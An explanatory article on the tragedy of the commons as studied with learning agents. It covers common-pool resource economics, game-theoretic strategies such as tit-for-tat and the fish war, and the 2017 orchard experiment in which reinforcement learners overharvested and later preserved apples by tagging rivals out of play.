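# Can learning agents solve the tragedy of the commons without hand-coded strategies?

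## What is a commons problem, and what does it mean to learn in one?

The tragedy of the commons is the depletion of a shared resource because each user gains from taking more while everyone shares the loss. Economists and ecologists have debated it for more than half a century, mostly in relation to fisheries, pastures and groundwater. More recently, computer scientists have studied it using learning agents, which are programs that observe their surroundings, act, and adjust their behaviour according to the rewards they receive. They ask whether several such agents, each rewarded only for what it takes, can learn to harvest sustainably without being programmed with a strategy for doing so. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) reported an experiment, run largely at DeepMind, in which agents sometimes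 did this by knocking one another out of play.

### Shared resources and how users deplete them

A commons problem involves what economists call a common-pool resource. It is hard to keep people from using such a resource, and whatever one user takes is no longer there for the others. Examples include fish in a lake, grass on an open pasture, and water in an aquifer under many farms. A radio broadcast is not a common-pool resource because, although it is also hard to keep people from listening, one listener leaves no less for the others.

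A renewable resource has a stock and a flow. The stock is the amount in the lake or field at a given moment, and the flow is the new growth it produces. Users harvest the flow, but its size depends on the stock, so a harvest that reduces the stock also reduces later harvests. Sustainable appropriation means harvesting no faster than the resource regrows.

A commons problem arises because a user who takes one more unit of a shared resource keeps all of it, while the damage to the stock is spread over everyone. Economic theory, as Perolat and colleagues summarise it, predicts that users will keep taking as long as each one's share of the damage from another unit is smaller than the gain from having it. A user who foresees this cannot stop it alone, since holding back means giving up that gain and still bearing the damage from everyone else's use.

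The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the problem its popular name, the tragedy of the commons, in a 1968 article. He thought that users of an open commons would inevitably ruin it, and proposed as remedies "either socialism or the privatism of free enterprise". Three decades later, Ostrom, Burger and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Revisiting the Commons* and concluded that such tragedies are "real, but not inevitable". One of their examples is the grassland across northern China, Mongolia and southern Siberia. About three-quarters of the pasture in the Russian part had degraded, and more than a third in the Chinese part, after both states had imposed collectives with permanent settlements. In the Mongolian part, where herders had kept their group property and still moved between seasonal pastures, about a tenth had degraded. The three countries differ in more than their property rules,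 so the comparison cannot settle what caused the damage, but it counts against the view that state or private ownership must do better than community ownership.

Hardin's prediction assumes that each user is what Ostrom and colleagues describe as a selfish person without norms who maximises short-run results. Field studies and laboratory experiments contradict this assumption when people can talk to one another, punish one another or make new rules. A simple learning agent is fairly close to Hardin's user, since it has no norms and usually can't communicate with other agents.

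In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. In a commons, users can reach an equilibrium that leaves all of them worse off than if they had all used less of the resource.

### Five fishers and a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation platform called GovSim to test whether groups of language models can look after a shared resource. In its best-known scenario, five fishers share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, the fishers privately choose how much to catch, and all five catches happen at once. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good. The simulation runs for 12 months.

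The five fishers can catch half the fish in a full lake each month without harm, because the remaining 50 tons double back to 100. Shared equally, that is 10 tons per fisher per month, or 120 tons over the year. If they instead empty the lake in the first month, they get 20 tons each and nothing afterwards. Catching less than 10 tons each from a full lake gains them nothing, because the stock cannot grow past 100 tons.

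Restraint yields six times as much fish as plunder, but a single fisher can still gain by taking an extra ton. Suppose the fishers usually leave 50 tons in the water and split whatever is above that equally. If one of them takes 11 tons instead of 10, the remaining 49 tons grow to 98, so the next month the group has 48 tons to split instead of 50. The taker bears only a fifth of that 2-ton loss, or 0.4 tons, and comes out 0.6 tons ahead over the two months. Each of the other four ends up 0.4 tons behind.

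With n fishers in place of five, the taker gains 1 ton now and loses 2/n tons next month. Most people, and most learning agents, also count later rewards for less than present ones. A discount factor, written γ (gamma), captures this: it is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts today. Taking the extra ton then pays whenever

1 > 2γ/n

A fisher alone on the lake has n = 1 and bears the whole loss. At γ = 0.9, taking the extra ton means losing 1.8 tons in today's terms, so the fisher should leave it in the water. A lone fisher would take it only if they valued next month's catch at less than half of this month's. With two fishers the condition becomes 1 > γ, which holds with any discounting. With five fishers the extra ton is worth taking even without discounting, and with 200 the taker's share of the loss is a hundredth of a ton. The same arithmetic applies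 to each further ton until the extra catch reaches 25 tons, at which point the lake regrows only to 50 and there is nothing to split the following month.

This calculation assumes that the group repairs the damage together. If all five go back to taking 10 tons each, however many fish are left, the shortfall doubles every month. The stock starts the second month at 98 tons and then falls to 96, 92, 84, 68 and 36. In the seventh month the fishers want 50 tons but can catch only the 36 that remain, which leaves no fish to reproduce. Taking one surplus ton in a single month has cut the year's total catch from 600 tons to 337. The calculation also leaves out retaliation. If the others respond to a large catch with large catches of their own, the fisher who started it may lose far more than 0.4 tons. Much of the game theory of cooperation concerns whether threats to retaliate are credible.

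Once the others are all asking for more than the lake holds, though, a fisher gains nothing by holding back, because the rest take whatever one leaves. Five fishers who each ask for everything are therefore in a Nash equilibrium, where each gets 20 tons out of a possible 120.

The total catch falls only if each fisher takes less or fewer of them fish. The effective population size is the average number of agents able to harvest at any moment, which can be well below the size of the group. The carrying capacity is the largest number of harvesters that the resource can support without being depleted. (In fisheries, the phrase often means the largest stock the water can hold, which in this lake is 100 tons.) If every fisher takes 10 tons a month, a full lake has a carrying capacity of five, and ten fishers would empty it in the first month. But if five of the ten sat out each month, the effective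 population size would be five and the lake would last, even though those who fished still took their full 10 tons. The 2017 experiment included a way to make agents sit out, which GovSim lacks.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes something about its situation, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. It isn't told which action was right, so it has to try actions to find out which ones bring more reward. The effect of an action may show up only many steps later.

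The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes. For a fisher, a policy might prescribe a catch of 10 tons when the lake is full and nothing when it is half empty. Learning means changing the policy so as to raise the discounted return, which is the sum of all future rewards with each one marked down for its distance:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ = 0.9, catching 10 tons every month forever has a discounted return of 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, while taking 20 tons now and nothing afterwards has a return of 20. The two returns are equal at γ = 0.5, so a learner doesn't need to be especially patient to prefer the steady catch if it can choose between the two. In a group it usually can't, because no single fisher decides whether the lake lasts.

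Q-learning is one of the simplest methods for improving a policy, and a version of it drives the agents in the 2017 experiment. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The entry is an estimate of the discounted return from taking that action in that state and acting as well as possible from then on. After each step the agent compares the old estimate with what has just happened and moves part of the way towards the new evidence:

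Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The bracket holds the reward r plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state s′. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. For example, suppose a fisher on a full lake has a table that starts at zero, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The fisher catches 10 tons and finds the lake full again a month later. The bracket equals 10, so the entry for "full lake, take 10" rises from 0 to 5. The next time, the bracket equals 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5, and the entry rises to 9.75. If the lake keeps refilling, the entry climbs towards 100, the true value of a sustainable catch. Each update passes some of the value of later rewards back to earlier entries in the table, so the agent can learn without being told how fish breed.

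An agent improves the estimates in its table only for actions it has tried. If it always picked the action with the highest current estimate, it might settle on the first tolerable catch and never discover a better one. The usual remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent acts at random with a small probability ε (epsilon) and otherwise takes the action that looks best. When there are too many states for a table, as when the agent sees an image of its surroundings, a neural network can estimate the values instead. Perolat and colleagues used such a network.

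### When the others are learning too

When several agents share a resource, the setting becomes a Markov game, in which the agents act at the same time, each gets its own reward, and their joint action changes the state. In the fishery, the state is the amount of fish at the start of the month, an action is a catch, and a reward is the tonnage landed. The doubling rule links one state to the next. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) models the fishery this way for learning agents that do not talk to each other. The agents choose among eight catches between 0 and 50 tons. When the requests exceed the fish in the lake, the simulation hands out the fish one ton at a time, each to a random agent whose request is not yet filled. In many Markov games, each agent must act on only a partial view of the state.

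The simplest way to learn in such a game is independent learning, in which each agent learns only from its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of its environment. This suits the commons question because it gives the agents no shared plan and no concern for one another. However, standard proofs that Q-learning finds the right values assume that the same action in the same state always leads to the same distribution of results, which may not hold when the other agents are also learning.

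The lake shows how that assumption fails. Early in training, a fisher takes 10 tons from a full lake, the other four take 10 tons each, and a month later the lake is full again. Once the others have learned to take 20 tons each, our fisher again takes 10 tons from a full lake, but the lake regrows only to 20 tons, though nothing about the fish has changed. The fisher's old estimate of the result is now wrong, and by the time it corrects the estimate, the others may have changed their behavior again. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this the moving-target problem and points out that an agent can't average the drift away like random noise, because it comes from the others' own learning.

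How much harm this does varies. According to an earlier survey, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), independent learners may never settle on stable behaviour outside some special settings, but they often perform acceptably in practice. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) describes them as slow to adapt when other agents change their policies.

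Agents can settle into stable behaviour that still empties the lake, because taking everything is a sound response to others who take everything. Other agents' changing behaviour therefore doesn't explain every collapse. In the fishery of Bharadwaj and colleagues, five independent Q-learners with a discount factor of 0.9 ended up requesting an average of 48 tons each from a full lake. The lake collapsed in the first month, and each agent got 20 tons. The training may have contributed. Agents acted at random half the time, and a random pick from the eight possible catches averages about 21 tons, so an agent's four neighbours would remove over 40 tons a month through random moves alone, leaving it little chance to learn the benefit of restraint.

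### What the designer still decides

A hand-coded strategy is a rule of behaviour that the modeller writes and the agent does not learn. The classic example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. By filling a simulated world with tit-for-tat players, a modeller can find out how well the strategy does there, but not whether anyone would have come up with it. Perolat and colleagues draw this contrast with their own agents, which had to learn how to carry out any strategy at all from movements such as stepping forward and turning. Behaviour is called emergent when it arises from learning under the rules of the environment, without being programmed or directly rewarded.

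Even without hand-coded strategies, a designer still decides how fast the fish breed, what each agent can observe, how heavily it discounts the future and how often it tries a random action. The designer also chooses whether to reward each agent for its own harvest (individual reward) or for the group's total (common reward). Most importantly, the designer writes the list of possible actions, and an agent cannot learn to do anything that is not on it. For example, fishers who can only choose how much to catch will never drive a rival off the water, but agents with a beam that removes others from play might.

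These choices, rather than learning, can account for much of the agents' success in preserving a commons. If the designer of the fishery removed every catch above 10 tons from the list, five agents could not overfish a full lake however badly they learned.

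## What do game-theoretic models assume about strategies?

Perolat and colleagues contrast learned strategies with hand-coded ones. This contrast holds for a well-known line of research in which people write strategies and let them compete, but not for the standard economic model of a shared fishery. In that model, the modeller specifies how the fish breed and what the users want, then works out how much the users will catch, rather than writing strategies for them.

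### Tit-for-tat and its rivals

Tit-for-tat comes from work on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the usual version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

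Repeating the game changes this because a player can reward or punish the other's earlier moves, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for the repeated game and played them against one another. Tit-for-tat, which the psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted, had the highest total score in the first tournament, with 14 entries, and in the second, with 62. It can't outscore its opponent in any single match because it never defects first, but it won overall by doing fairly well against almost everyone.

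Two tit-for-tat players have reason to keep cooperating only if they care enough about later rounds. Because tit-for-tat looks back only one move, an opponent needs to compare only three plans: always cooperate, always defect, or alternate between the two, starting with a defection. With a discount factor γ, their values are:

- always cooperate: 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ)
- always defect: 5 + γ + γ² + … = 5 + γ/(1 − γ)
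- alternate: 5 + 0 + 5γ² + … = 5/(1 − γ²)

Against tit-for-tat, cooperating does at least as well as constant defection when γ ≥ 1/2. It does at least as well as alternating between defection and cooperation when 3(1 + γ) ≥ 5, or γ ≥ 2/3, so tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium against itself when γ is at least 2/3. If γ is the chance of another round, this means the game must last at least three rounds on average.

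Tit-for-tat performs badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other copies the defection in the next round, while the first goes back to cooperating. They then take turns defecting until another accident, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift…*, reported the success of win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy without this weakness. It repeats its last move after a good payoff (5 or 3) and switches after a bad one (1 or 0). After an accidental defection, the defector has earned 5 and defects again, while the other player has earned 0 and switches to defecting. Both then get 1 point, both switch, and cooperation resumes. The strategy also exploits players who cooperate unconditionally, which stops them from spreading through the population and being exploited by defectors.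 However, it deters defection less than tit-for-tat does. With the payoffs above, a player who defects against it gains 2 points in one round and loses 2 in the next, so defecting is advantageous if later points are discounted at all.

Win-stay, lose-shift was only partly designed by hand, though Perolat and colleagues list it among the strategies that modellers "hand engineer". Nowak and Sigmund defined a strategy as a set of probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. They then ran simulations in which strategies mutated and the more successful ones left more copies, and they had not expected win-stay, lose-shift to do so well.

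### Why tit-for-tat fits a commons badly

A tit-for-tat player who retaliates hurts only the player who defected. In the five-fisher lake, the only way to retaliate is to catch more fish, which hurts the three innocent fishers as much as the offender. If they also follow tit-for-tat, they now have two large catches to retaliate against.

With more than two players, a reciprocal rule must also specify how many defectors to tolerate. One version, proportional tit-for-tat, cooperates with a probability equal to the share of the others who cooperated last time. If one of five fishers defects, each of the other four cooperates in the next round with probability 3/4, and the chance that all four do is about a third. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, a simulation study of this and related rules, found that their success depended critically on group size.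 Small groups behaved much like pairs, while larger ones favoured selfish strategies.

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson had reached a similar conclusion in 1988. In their model, players cooperated only if enough of the others had done so in the previous round. They found that such reciprocity can evolve fairly easily in pairs but is unlikely to evolve in sizeable groups. Part of the difficulty is that larger groups are less likely to consist entirely of reciprocators. Suppose that 90 per cent of a population are reciprocators who insist on everyone else cooperating, and that groups form at random. A reciprocator's partners are then all reciprocators 90 per cent of the time in pairs, 66 per cent of the time in groups of five, and 31 per cent of the time in groups of twelve. A more tolerant rule would sustain cooperation in more of these groups, but it would also let defectors benefit from it.

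Takezawa, in *Revisiting 'The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups'*, called this conclusion premature because it rested on all-or-nothing responses. A harvest can be of any size, so a fisher can respond to others' overfishing with a slightly larger catch. In a 2010 paper of the same title, Takezawa and Price let players match their level of cooperation to that of the group. Reciprocity then took over from a much wider range of starting populations, but it could realistically spread among unconditional defectors only when cooperation was almost as productive as the model allowed. They concluded that graded responses make reciprocity easier to evolve in large groups "only under unusual circumstances".

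A commons also changes as people use it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are the same in every round, so two players who have punished each other can go back to earning 3 points each. Fishers who retaliate may leave too few fish to go back to their earlier catches. Suppose one fisher takes 11 tons from the full lake, and the following month the other four take 20 tons each while the offender returns to 10. The lake falls from 98 tons to 8, and it would then take three months without any fishing to refill.

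Finally, reciprocity requires users to know who did what. The review *Reciprocity* cites theoretical work in which error rates of just 2 per cent made reciprocity unlikely to evolve in groups of four. If each member errs independently at that rate, somebody makes a mistake about once every 13 rounds in a group of four, and more than once every five rounds in a group of twelve. In experiments that the review describes, people made errors more than 20 per cent of the time when keeping track of ten partners.

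### The fish war: strategies from a calculation

*The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) models two users who share a fish stock and each take account of what the other will do. The model does not use reciprocity. Later work extended it to any number of users.

If the users leave an amount y in the water, the stock at the start of the next period is yᵃ, where the growth exponent a lies between 0 and 1. In these units, an unfished stock settles at 1. A depleted stock grows proportionally faster. With a = 0.5, for example, a remaining stock of 0.25 grows to 0.5, while one of 0.81 grows to 0.9. Each user values a catch at its logarithm, so doubling a small catch is worth as much as doubling a large one, and catching nothing is infinitely bad. Users discount later periods by γ.

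Suppose that each user's catch may depend only on the current stock. Economists call such a rule a Markov strategy. The calculation looks for an equilibrium in which every user takes the same fixed share of the stock:

1. When everyone takes fixed shares, the value of a stock x to one user has the form A log x + B, where A and B are constants. A stock that is 1 per cent larger gives a catch 1 per cent larger now and a stock about a per cent larger next period. Therefore A = 1 + aγA, which gives A = 1/(1 − aγ).
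2. Let m be what remains after the other users have taken their catch. The user chooses a catch c to make log c + aγA log(m − c) as large as possible. The best choice is c = (1 − aγ)m, which leaves a fraction aγ of m in the water.
3. Let s be the fraction of the whole stock that remains after everyone has fished, and h each user's catch as a fraction of that stock. From one user's point of view, the others leave s + h, so s = aγ(s + h). All the fractions add up to one, so s + nh = 1.

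Solving these two equations gives

s = aγ / (n(1 − aγ) + aγ)

This agrees with the two-user solution in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* (Amir and Nannerup, 2000) and the n-user formula in *Strategic Exploitation of a Common-Property Resource under Uncertainty* (Antoniadou, Koulovatianos and Mirman, 2007). The table shows the formula's results for a = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. When the growth exponent a is 0.5, the stock at the start of each period eventually settles at a value equal to the fraction left.

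| Users | Fraction left, and long-run stock | Long-run total catch | Long-run catch per user | Catch per user if all acted as a single owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.248 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.206 | 0.103 | 0.124 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.121 | 0.024 | 0.050 |
| 12 | 0.06 | 0.060 | 0.005 | 0.021 |

Twelve users keep the fish stock at about 6 per cent of its unfished level and together catch about a quarter of what a single owner would. Each foresees the decline and responds as well as possible to the other eleven, who would take 86 per cent of any fish that a more restrained user left behind.

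The outcome depends on the number of independent decisions, which can be smaller than the number of boats. *Fish Wars* extends the model to countries that form coalitions. With logarithmic utility, a bloc that divides its catch equally makes the same choice as a single user. Twelve users in three such blocs would therefore leave 21 per cent of the stock in the water.

Antoniadou and colleagues proved that adding a user raises the total share harvested in every game of a broader family, those with a single equilibrium in which all users take the same fixed share. They also let the growth of the stock vary randomly. Random growth doesn't change the share users take in Levhari and Mirman's model, but this result is specific to logarithmic utility. In a more general version, uncertain growth leads users to harvest more if they are less risk-averse than logarithmic utility implies, and less if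 they are more risk-averse.

Researchers still derive strategies in this way. *Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games* (2025) models a population of fishers so large that none notices their own effect on the stock. Each fisher chooses how quickly to raise or lower their fishing effort, and in equilibrium that choice is the best response to the average effort of all the fishers. Their behaviour follows from the model's equations once the growth of the fish, the price and the cost of effort are specified.

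### What a strategy may depend on

The fish war model has no hand-coded strategies, but the modeller still chooses what a catch can depend on, and that choice affects the result. Amir and Nannerup showed this by changing only that choice and keeping the fish and the users the same.

If all users must commit at the start to a complete schedule of catches, the equilibrium is as good as joint ownership, even though the users are no less selfish. A user who leaves some fish in the water no longer loses part of them to the others, because their catches are already fixed. If catches can respond to the current stock, the others take a share of whatever one user saves, so saving becomes less attractive. Amir and Nannerup suggested that a regulator could use this result by having fishers submit binding catch plans, but they cautioned that the argument needs a predictable stock and users who affect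 one another only through the stock.

Whether users follow binding schedules or respond to the current stock can decide whether a resource survives. Under the growth rule yᵃ, the stock never reaches zero, so Amir and Nannerup also considered a stock that grows by a constant percentage. With γ = 0.9, two users together leave 90 per cent of the stock each period if they follow binding schedules and 82 per cent if they respond to its current level. If what remains grows by 15 per cent a period, the stock increases by 3.5 per cent in the first case and shrinks by 6 per cent in the second.

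Binding schedules are not always better. In a different resource model, *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources* (2025) found that users who responded to current conditions came close to the cooperative outcome, while some equilibria with fixed schedules were far from it.

Catches can also depend on the past, which makes retaliation possible again. In *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, Cave (1987) studied fish-war users who agree on a harvest and return permanently to the competitive equilibrium if either breaks the agreement. The threat is credible because the punishment is itself an equilibrium, so once everyone is overfishing, nobody gains by stopping alone. For two users and a = 0.5, the threat can sustain the best joint harvest if γ is at least about 0.55. With twelve users, the same calculation raises the threshold only to about 0.62.

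Boyd and Richerson's result need not contradict this, because they asked whether reciprocity would spread in a population that also contained defectors. Cave's users have already adopted the agreement, know the rule and can see every catch, so a threat that hurts all of them can keep a large group cooperating without targeting anyone. Cave also examined a weakness of this threat. After a violation, everyone would be better off if they all forgot about it and started again, and a user who expects this has less to fear from breaking the agreement.

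Cave's result is one case of a general pattern described by the folk theorems, so called because the basic idea circulated among game theorists before anyone published it. If the players in a repeated game are patient enough, almost any average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, as long as the game's moves can produce them and each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. In the prisoner's dilemma above, that lowest payoff is 1 point a round, because a player can always defect. Both players can therefore average 3 points in equilibrium. They can also average 4 and 1.5, by switching between mutual cooperation and rounds in which only the first player defects. The second player accepts this because the alternative is mutual defection.

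Similar theorems exist for games with a changing state, including Markov games. They usually require that the long-run payoffs players can reach do not depend on the starting state. A lake where the fish can die out permanently violates that condition, because no agreement can produce a payoff once the fish are gone.

### Assumed, derived and learned strategies

Every approach limits the strategies that agents can use, but who sets the limits and how varies. Axelrod's contestants wrote complete strategies. Nowak and Sigmund defined a family of strategies and used selection to search it. In the fish war, the modeller decides whether catches may depend on the date, the stock or the past, then calculates the equilibrium. Perolat and colleagues gave their agents a view of their surroundings and eight actions: four kinds of step, two turns, standing still and firing a beam. Any strategy for saving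 the resource had to combine these actions, so the agents could arrive at one that nobody had written down.

Their agents were also more limited than game-theoretic players. Each chose its action from its current view alone, with no memory of earlier steps, so past events could affect its choice only if they had left visible traces. Such an agent can't carry out a threat like Cave's, because it has no record of who broke an agreement. It can only use something close to a Markov strategy, the type that produces the worst overfishing in the fish war. It also sees only part of the map, which limits it further.

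Learning agents also have to learn the movements that carry out a strategy, whereas a user in the fish war who decides to take 8 per cent of the stock gets it. This makes a learning agent's failures harder to interpret. Overfishing in the fish war is always a best response, but a learning agent may overfish because restraint wouldn't benefit it or because it never learned how to fish less.

The approaches also differ in what they predict. With Markov strategies, the fish war gives a definite harvest for any number of users. Once strategies can depend on the past, the folk theorems allow so many equilibria that the theory no longer predicts which one will occur. A learning experiment produces a particular outcome and shows how the agents reached it, but another run or different training settings may produce a different outcome, and the agents may not have reached an equilibrium. Perolat and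 colleagues had no formula for checking whether theirs had, so they estimated the payoffs by simulation and plotted them in Schelling diagrams, which show how the payoff of each of two choices changes with the number of others who make one of them.

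## What did the 2017 experiment with learning agents do and find?

Perolat and colleagues put twelve learning agents in a simulated orchard and rewarded each one only for the apples it collected. At first the agents were too clumsy to harm the orchard. After about 900 rounds of practice, they were stripping it bare. After about 1,500, the harvest began to recover as they learned to remove one another from play.

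### The commons game

The orchard, which Perolat and colleagues call the commons game, is a grid of squares with apples on some of them. An agent collects an apple by stepping onto its square, for a reward of 1. The game runs in episodes of 1,000 steps, after which the orchard returns to its starting state, so agents that ruin it always get a fresh one to practise on. (Elsewhere the paper gives the length of an episode as 1,100 steps. The difference is too small to affect the results much.)

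A picked apple can grow back in the same place. Its chance of doing so at each step depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it:

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

The average wait for an apple to regrow is 1 divided by its chance of regrowing at each time step, if the number of neighbouring apples stays the same. Thinning a patch therefore slows regrowth long before the patch is empty. Once a neighbourhood has no apples left, none grow there for the rest of the episode.

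In an isolated patch of five apple squares in the shape of a plus sign, each square is within two squares of the other four. If three apples are left, the two empty squares each have a 5 per cent chance of regrowth per step, so a new apple appears about every 10 steps. If two are left, the three empty squares each have a 1 per cent chance, and a new apple takes about 33 steps. Going from three apples to two therefore cuts the patch's growth by 70 per cent. An agent that always leaves three apples can collect about 100 from this patch in an episode, while one that strips it gets five.

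The game resembles laboratory experiments in which people move figures around a screen to collect tokens. In one task from *Learning from regulatory failure*, four players share a 26-by-26 grid for four minutes and earn two cents per token. New tokens appear faster where tokens are dense, and none appear once the players have taken them all. In some of these experiments, players can also pay a fee to fine one another.

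Perolat and colleagues replaced the fine with a beam that an agent can fire in the direction it is facing. Any agent in the beam's path is out of play for 25 steps, or 2.5 per cent of an episode. The beam doesn't directly change either agent's reward, but the target misses apples it could have picked, and the agent that fires loses time chasing and aiming.

They argued that the beam was more realistic than a fine because it affects the game itself and not just the scores. A reviewer for NIPS (2017), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, was not convinced and thought the two might model different incentives. But the beam has an advantage for finding out what agents can discover by themselves, because it can affect rewards only through the apples that agents pick, whereas a fine changes an agent's reward directly.

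The beam is five squares wide, but the published paper gives its length as 20 squares in the description of the simulation and 10 in the caption to the main results. The main results probably come from the shorter beam, since the caption refers to them specifically. The difference could matter because a 20-square beam covers twice the area, making a rival easier to hit.

The beam came from Gathering, an earlier two-player game that Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues built at the same laboratory and described in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). Unlike the commons game, Gathering did not let agents destroy the supply of apples they competed for, because each apple came back a fixed time after an agent picked it, however few were left.

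### What the agents see and how they learn

Each agent sees a rectangle of the grid that extends 20 squares ahead of it and 10 to either side. In this view, the agent itself appears blue and all other agents appear red. It therefore cannot tell its rivals apart, which would make tit-for-tat hard to carry out even if it could remember earlier steps.

The view goes into a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each. The network estimates the discounted return from each of eight actions (four steps, two turns, standing still and firing the beam). Each agent learns independently. The NIPS reviewer who questioned the beam described the network as "fairly small" and not really deep, and suggested that an even simpler method would probably have been enough. If so, the agents' behaviour did not depend on much computing power.

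The agents start by choosing every action at random, and the share of random actions then falls steadily to one in ten. Since firing is one of eight actions, an untrained agent fires on about an eighth of its steps, or up to 125 times an episode, without aiming at anyone. Even at the end of training, an agent that stays in play for a whole episode would fire about a dozen shots by chance.

The discount factor is 0.99 per step. An apple 100 steps away is then worth 0.37 of an apple now, and one 500 steps away is worth less than 0.01. Agents with this discount factor have reason to protect a patch they will return to soon, but almost none to worry about an orchard that will be empty half an episode later. (The learning rule printed in the paper leaves out the discount factor. This looks like a slip, because the paper includes it in the agents' goal and settings, and Leibo and colleagues include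 it in the rule for their very similar agents.)

### Four measures of a group

A single agent's score shows little about the state of the orchard or of the other agents. Perolat and colleagues therefore defined four measures for the whole group. For N agents in an episode of T steps, where Rᵢ is the number of apples that agent i collects, they are:

- efficiency: U = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / T
- equality: E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)
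- sustainability: S = (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N) / N, where tᵢ is the average step at which agent i collects its apples
- peace: P = (NT − number of steps that agents spend out of play, added up over all agents) / T

The formulas give the values for one episode, and the measures themselves are averages over episodes.

Efficiency is the number of apples the whole group collects per step. The paper describes it as an average over players, but the formula divides by the number of steps. With a fixed number of agents and steps, the two versions are proportional, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison between early and late training.

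The equality score is based on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. The score is 1 if all agents collect the same number of apples and 1/N if one of N agents collects them all, which is about 0.08 for twelve agents.

Sustainability measures when agents collect apples. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a steady harvest scores about 500, while one that is steady for 200 steps and then stops scores about 100. However, a group that picks very few apples at a steady pace also scores about 500, so sustainability has to be read together with efficiency. A group can score more than 500 by waiting. In the human task described above, the best way to conserve the tokens is to leave them alone for the first two of the four minutes.

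Peace is the average number of agents in play. It equals 12 if nobody is hit. Each hit removes one agent for 25 steps, which lowers peace by 0.025, so 120 hits in an episode would reduce it from 12 to 9. Missed shots don't affect it. Some later work divides peace by the number of agents so that it runs from 0 to 1.

### One agent alone

Perolat and colleagues first trained a single agent on a small map, where an agent moving at random would sometimes pick every apple and so destroy its own supply. The agent's return rose steadily during training, and it learned a nearly optimal policy for that map, harvesting without running out of apples.

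This result helps show whether the twelve agents overharvested for lack of incentive or lack of skill. The lone agent had the same kind of network and the same actions, and it learned to harvest sustainably when all the losses from depletion fell on it. But its task was easier, because the map was smaller and no other agents were changing the orchard while it learned.

For the group, Perolat and colleagues used a much larger open map. They designed it so that a single agent could not remove all the apples, but several agents harvesting at once could fairly easily. This made a tragedy possible, but the group could avoid it by having fewer agents harvest.

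### Naivety, tragedy and maturity

Training on the open map went through three phases, which Perolat and colleagues named naivety, tragedy and maturity.

The naive phase lasted about 900 episodes. At first the agents wandered at random and picked up apples when they happened to step on them. This was inefficient, but it kept the orchard full, and the group's total harvest was close to the highest it would ever reach. A video recorded after 100 episodes shows plenty of apples throughout. The agents gradually learned to head for the densest patches. They also stopped firing the beam, which brought them no benefit while apples were plentiful, and peace rose. It would have risen somewhat even if they had learned nothing about the beam, because they were also taking fewer random actions.

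Sustainability was already falling during this phase, as the agents collected apples earlier and earlier in each episode. At around episode 900 it dropped sharply, and the tragedy phase began. All the agents now harvested as fast as they could, which left the apples no time to grow back. In a video recorded after 1,100 episodes, the orchard is empty by about step 500, and no more apples can grow. At the lowest point, the agents collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting at random.

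Recovery began at around episode 1,500. When apples were very scarce, the agents learned to tag rivals that might take the apples they were after. They gradually began tagging when apples were less scarce, and eventually did so even when apples were fairly abundant. The peace measure fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose because fewer agents were harvesting at any moment and the orchard had time to regrow. In a video recorded after 3,900 episodes, apples last until the end.

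In *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) had found a similar link between scarcity and tagging in Gathering. They trained pairs of agents, varying how long a picked apple took to return and the penalty for being hit. The agents used the beam more when apples were scarce and when a hit kept the other agent out for longer. They explain that removing the other agent gives the one that fired some time alone with the remaining apples. In the commons game, the agents themselves caused the scarcity that started the tagging.

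Efficiency and sustainability eventually rose slightly above their levels before the tragedy. After thousands of episodes, the group was collecting only a little more than it had near the start, when its members were moving largely at random. Further training mostly reversed a decline that earlier training had caused.

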